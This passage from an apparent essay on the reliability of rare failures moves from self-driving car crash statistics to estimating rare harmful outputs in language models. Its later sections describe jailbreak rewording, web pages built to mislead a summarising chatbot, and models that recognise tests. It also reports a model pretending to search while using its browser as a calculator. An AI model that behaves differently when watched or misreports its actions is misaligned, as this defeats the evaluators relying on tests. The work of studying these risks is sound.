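A rare fault could make that proportion much higher. The Cruise car made a collision worse by driving on with a person underneath it, which few human drivers would have done. Waymo's improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 percent below the human figure, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below it. Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but the difference was not statistically significant.

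Investigators can sometimes learn more from one crash than from overall crash statistics. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica after braking, according to Waymo, from about 17 mph to 6. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. In the table, a crash like this is only one of 183 injuries, but an investigation can establish whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school and whether every other car with the same software would have done the same.

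### Software updates

The miles in a car's record count equally as evidence only if the car stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper, pointing out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes the system and its use don't change. Both change for automated cars, because companies keep revising the software and expanding to new places.

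Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and drove another 50.7 million in the next three months. If it replaced its software every three months and only the current version's miles counted, three months at that pace without a death would put the upper limit on its death rate at 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

Ignoring all earlier miles is too strict, because most updates leave much of the software alone. Suppose instead that each update halves the weight of earlier miles. If the fleet kept driving 50.7 million miles per version, its effective record would be

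50.7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) million miles,

which never exceeds about 101 million. The limit on the death rate would then never fall below about 3 per 100 million miles, however many years the cars drove without killing anyone. Only a larger fleet, less frequent updates or good reasons to give the old miles more weight could lower it.

Developers can supply such reasons by running new software on recordings of earlier drives and examining every difference. This is difficult because a recording can't show how other road users would have responded if the car had behaved differently.

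Software updates weaken past evidence against a system as well as past evidence for it. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that is right, the crash is much weaker evidence against the new version. But if the company dismissed the crash because it involved old software, it could not fairly count all of that software's successful trips.

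### Miles that test the same thing

The rule of three also assumes that each mile is an independent draw from the conditions the car will face. But Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the cities where they operate get no significant snow. The record therefore contains almost no evidence about how the cars perform in snow, and driving a billion more miles in Phoenix would not add any.

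For a fault that appears only in certain circumstances, the n in the rule of three is the number of times those circumstances have arisen. If a fleet has encountered 30 pedestrians knocked into its path by another car, and handled all of them correctly, the rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation at 3/30, or 10 percent. If such a situation arises once in 500 million miles, a fleet with Waymo's mileage has a 58 percent chance of never having encountered it.

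Uber's 50,000 trips had the same weakness. They repeated one 11-mile loop, so they gave plenty of evidence about its junctions and traffic lights but perhaps very little about people pushing bicycles across it at night. Uber had restricted its tests by speed, road type and weather, but these restrictions would have excluded Herzberg's case only if they had also mentioned people crossing away from a crosswalk.

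Failures can also come in clusters. When a human driver falls asleep, other drivers usually stay awake, but thousands of automated cars can run the same software, so if a storm or a new road layout triggers a fault, many may fail on the same day. A fleet can have a low average failure rate for years because no such event has happened yet.

### Simulation and importance sampling

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as one way to supplement test drives. A computer can simulate many more miles than a fleet can drive, but in ordinary simulation nearly all of those miles are uneventful. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations common in the simulation and then corrects the results for how rare they are on real roads.

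Suppose that in one drive out of 100,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van just ahead of the car. Engineers change the simulator so that this happens in half of the drives. Each failure in such a drive then gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one:

0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002.

The engineers simulate 10,000 drives, and the car hits the pedestrian in 100 of them. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of drives:

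(100 × 0.00002) / 10,000 = 0.0000002,

or one collision in 5 million drives. With 100 failures, random error in this estimate is about 20 percent either way. Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million drives to produce as many failures.

This is a huge saving, but the estimate is reliable only for the kind of failure that the engineers made common. In the other 5,000 drives, nobody stepped out and nothing went wrong. By the rule of three, those drives set an upper limit of about 6 in 10,000 on the rate of other failures, which is 3,000 times the estimated rate for pedestrians behind vans. One failure in those drives would have raised the overall estimate about a thousandfold.

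The method also requires engineers to know how often people step out from behind vans. If it happens five times as often as they assume, the true collision rate is five times their estimate. The simulated car also has to behave like the real one. Volvo simulated the crash in Tempe with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

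The hardest requirement is to think of the right situation to simulate. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could be expected to track a pedestrian through an impact like the one in San Francisco. People who think a situation is that far-fetched are unlikely to put it in half of their simulated drives. Engineers can reduce this problem by using a program that varies the traffic to search for failures, but it can only search situations that the simulator can represent.

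### What a success rate can support

A success rate, however high, cannot by itself support a claim about errors too rare to be expected in a record of that length. If reliability is the observed frequency of correct outputs, Uber's software could have been perfectly reliable on that route until the night the car killed Herzberg, and that reliability would not have protected her. If reliability is a propensity to produce correct outputs, people need reasons to think that unseen cases resemble the seen ones, and the success rate doesn't provide those reasons.

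This is less of a problem for Goldman than for Durán and Formanek, who want people to have grounds for calling a process reliable. For very rare errors, those grounds have to come mostly from indicators other than the driving record. Simulations, design studies and tests of dangerous situations can provide them, but each rests on assumptions that the cars haven't driven enough miles to check.

The rule of three also helps to show how much one grave error should change people's minds. If Uber's 50,000 trips had all been free of fatal errors, the upper limit on the rate would have been 6 in 100,000 trips. With one fatal error, it is about 9.5 in 100,000. Someone who had claimed no more than the record supported would therefore hardly have had to revise that claim after Herzberg's death. The death would have been stronger evidence against a claimed rate of one in a million, because at that rate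 there was only about a 5 percent chance of seeing a death so soon.

Humphreys would be right that the error should shake this second person's confidence, but the count is the weaker evidence. The NTSB found that the software discarded a person's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. This is much stronger evidence, because the next person to push a bicycle across that road at night would have been in similar danger.

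## Language models and harmful outputs too rare to appear in tests

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process billions of queries every day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's cars, by comparison, took years to drive 271 million miles. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in ten million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the problem, but a billion queries will produce about 100 such answers.

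If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 harmful answers in a billion uses. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in ten million would take 30 million tests without a failure, and someone would have to check every answer.

A harmful answer is an SIS-Error only if it misrepresents something, as an invented drug dose does and correct instructions for making a poison do not. Researchers can use the same methods to estimate how often either kind of answer occurs, provided they can tell which answers count as failures.

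A failure can be rare because few queries cause it, or because a query causes it only once in a while. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same query can get 9,999 safe answers and then a harmful one. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models that had been through safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

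Some of that rise may come from errors by the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm for about 63 percent of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Still, a single answer per request is clearly a poor guide to what a model may eventually produce.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

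Jones and colleagues measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a random answer to it shows the behaviour they are looking for. This is close to the kind of propensity Durán means when he calls an algorithm reliable. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent even if the model has never answered it harmfully in a test, so a test without failures can still contain information about risk.

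They then forecast how high the highest elicitation probability will be in a much larger set of queries. For this they use *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of record highs and lows, which engineers also use to estimate floods worse than any on record. If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the theory predicts that among the highest scores

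ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. The value of −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a factor of three quarters. Continuing the line gives these forecasts:

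| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1 percent |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56 percent |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1 percent |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4 percent |

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement had been 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 5.9 percent instead of 2.1. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

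Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. Another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers usually measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling thousands of answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

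The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. On average they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

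These results cover at most three orders of magnitude, whereas extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion uses spans six. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when users start asking different things.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that the forecast depends on the line staying straight and on the test containing the kinds of query that will later be the most dangerous. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the other queries.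 But ten million uses will include about 1,000 of the dangerous ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They split a set of tasks at random into a small group and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large group from the small one, and train the model to reduce the error. To keep the model from becoming easier to predict by becoming more dangerous, they let each score influence the training only when doing so would lower that score. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to reduce its risk cut the error by a factor of less than six. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut one small model's error by a factor of about three.

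This is an unusual way to obtain a reliability indicator, since developers normally look for evidence about an algorithm without changing the algorithm to fit the evidence. It seems legitimate if the risk score measures the real danger. But if the score covers only offensive first words, the training could make those predictable and leave other failures as hard to predict as before.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

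Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate small probabilities more directly. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and generated eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

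To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Two of the methods used importance sampling, the technique that makes simulated pedestrians step out more often and then corrects for it. Here they searched for inputs that made the target token more likely.

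Another method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, uses *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a token comes first only if both parts are unusual in a certain way, and each is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. The sample will contain six or seven examples of each unusual part but almost certainly none with both. Recombining the parts gives an estimated probability of about one in 100 million.

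This works only if the parts are independent. If the unusual values never occur together, the true probability is zero and the estimate is too high.

Importance sampling gave the best results, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton measured errors in a way that doesn't work for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that allows zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events because it had found no input that caused them. A developer who took an estimate of zero literally would conclude that the event was impossible.

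The recombination method tended to overestimate instead, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu added a method that estimates the probability in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for eight stages, the probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The staged method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It usually did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and worse when underestimates counted much more. For grave errors, a method that tends to overestimate seems preferable, unless its false alarms are so frequent that developers ignore them.

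Wu and Hilton still see promise in studying activations, because searching for a bad input can be hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Yet anyone can estimate the chance of that output by treating the hash as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method for calculating the average output of simple networks without running any sample inputs, using less computation than sampling. So far this works for wide, untrained networks, which are very different from chatbots.

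Other researchers keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a bad answer. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change to estimate the original model's rate. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, they checked them against only 10,000 answers per query from the unaltered model, so their estimates of rates far below 1 in 10,000 remain largely unconfirmed.

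In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event. For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. When each estimate used 128 answers from one small model, 95 percent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

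In the same paper, Yang and colleagues compared their method with the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which explores possible answers through a series of small changes. The second method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

| Study | What varies | Rarest cases checked | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The query | The worst query in about 90,000 | Claude models |
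| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | The input | One in a billion | Models with one to four layers |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer | About one in 10,000 | Five safety-trained chat models |
| Yang and colleagues | The answer | One in a billion | Two models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters |

The studies that estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion used small models, because it was practical to find the true probabilities only for those. The researchers also chose events that a computer can recognise exactly, such as the output of a certain token, while a harmful plan is much harder to define. Schwarzer and Niekum also worry that importance sampling may be dangerous even in a test, because it causes many severe failures on purpose.

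### Training on the failures that people find

Developers can also try to make the failures rarer. In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), researchers at Redwood Research tried this with a model that continued stories. They defined high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while the system is in use. They used continuations in which someone gets injured as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes, and trained a second model, a classifier, to detect and filter them out. Then they attacked the classifier with examples written by people, automatic paraphrases of earlier successful attacks, and texts that people had rewritten with a software tool. They trained the classifier on the successful attacks and repeated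 the process.

Adversarial training can prevent failures that nobody has yet met in ordinary use, but its effectiveness depends on how developers search for bad inputs. Wu and Hilton note that training against inputs found by one method generally gives little protection against those found by others. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and developers could waste effort on them.

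A successful attack shows that a model can fail, but not how often it does. If 50 people attack a model for a week and find nothing, they have learned something about how hard it is to break by their methods, but the failure could still exist. Estimating how likely it is in ordinary use would require knowing how their inputs compare with those of ordinary users.

Wu and Hilton suggest training a model directly to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from bad inputs the search has found. With methods based on activations, training could reduce the probability of failures for which nobody has found an example, but those methods are still too inaccurate to rely on. Training could also lower the estimate by making the model violate the method's assumptions, for instance by making the two recombined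 parts of an activation less independent.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Every probability in these studies applies to queries drawn at random from some source. An attacker can instead deliberately send the one query in ten million that produces a harmful output. Pawlowski and Barman raised this as an objection to computational reliabilism in 2025.

Suppose ordinary users get 100 harmful answers in a billion queries. Someone then finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in five and posts it online, and 10,000 people try it once. They get about 2,000 harmful answers, 20 times as many as the ordinary users got, although the model hasn't changed.

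An attacker may not need a clever prompt. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, asking it 10,000 times gives a 63 percent chance of at least one. Rewording the query can raise the chance much more. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most effective rewording.

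Durán could reply that this threatens society more than it threatens a user's justification. If someone asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol, she has no reason to doubt the answer just because strangers can trick the same program into insulting people. What matters for her is how reliably the program answers queries like hers. This reply is convincing as long as she writes the whole input. But when a chatbot summarises a web page for her, the page's author supplies part of the input and may have designed it to mislead the program, much as a printed sticker can make an image classifier misidentify an object as a toaster.

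He could also treat resistance to attack as something to test. Ferrario and colleagues already list robustness to shifts among the technical indicators of computational reliabilism. But an ordinary shift, like the arrival of face masks, doesn't respond to what the developers do. Attackers study a system's defences and look for whatever the developers forgot to test. A system's high success rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

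The objection limits what people can claim, but it doesn't refute computational reliabilism. A developer can say that a model rarely fails on a certain kind of traffic, or that skilled attackers needed a certain amount of effort to break it. These claims need different evidence, so a single failure rate cannot support both.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This holds for a car's software if it doesn't distinguish a test route from an ordinary road, but language models can often tell tests from real conversations.

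In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-5.2 by comparing conventional tests with real ChatGPT conversations.

| What they measured | Conventional tests | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the conversation afresh, classified it as a test | 98.9 to 100 percent | 5.4 percent |
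| The model's written reasoning said that someone was testing its alignment | 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment tests | 0.018 percent |
| The model reasoned about how others would grade or oversee it | 0.84 to 76 percent | 0.12 percent |

The first row shows GPT-5.2's ability to recognize tests when the researchers asked it directly whether a conversation was one. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The lower rates in the second row suggest that the model often doesn't raise the question unprompted, but they may be too low because they include only suspicions that the model wrote down.

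This could severely weaken the evidence from testing. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 98.9 percent of them, only about 110 of 10,000 tests would provide evidence about its behaviour in use. By the rule of three, 110 clean results put the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.7 percent, about 90 times the limit that the full 10,000 would have given. If the model recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

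There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves like this. But Williams and colleagues found that, according to an automatic judge, awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in realistic conversations. This makes a clean result on an obvious test less reassuring. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those too.

Williams and colleagues therefore *simulate deployment*. They take de-identified real conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then counts various kinds of misbehaviour. In simulations with GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in ordinary use.

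Researchers used simulations to predict how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

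The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest making dangerous conversations more common in the simulation and correcting for the change afterwards, but they have not yet done this.

Tests of what models can do are even further from measuring such rates. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports the length of task that a model can complete 50 or 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80 percent, the model fails one task in five. METR has no comparable figure for success rates such as 99.9 percent. Supporting one would take about 3,000 tasks of similar length without a failure. A failed task is also usually harmless, so these figures do not estimate how often a model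 does something dangerous.

### Durán's conditions applied to language models

The anti-bad-luck condition works badly for a program that chooses its words at random. Like an intermittent hardware fault, a harmful answer may not recur in a few reruns, even though the model has a lasting probability of producing it. The elicitation probability is a better tool because it estimates how often an error recurs, rather than whether it does. Researchers can measure it before release as well as after an incident.

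Simulated deployment offers a partial counterpart to conditional reliability. Williams and colleagues state that their forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled, and they found signs that more recent conversations would give better forecasts. A developer can therefore repeat the simulation as people's habits change. This works for misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 conversations, but attackers can send traffic unlike the sample at any time, and the developer may not notice.

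The anti-defeat clause has the clearest working counterpart. Researchers have found good reasons to stop relying on one answer per query, on tests that models recognise as tests, and on straight-line forecasts for toxic prompts, and have proposed a better indicator in each case. Williams and colleagues also fix their predictions before seeing the corresponding data from real use, which gives them a routine way to discover that an indicator is wrong. The clause prevents harm only if a developer acts on such a discovery, for example by delaying a release.

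Stronger social scrutiny is harder to organise, because outsiders usually lack the real conversations and the model's internal numbers. Angell and colleagues needed access to the model to estimate its rare answers. Outsiders can still run simulations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used it to predict rates of misbehaviour, and their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private data. That is accurate enough to check a company's claims about common misbehaviour. But they used 100,000 conversations per model, and a sample that size has only a 1 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.
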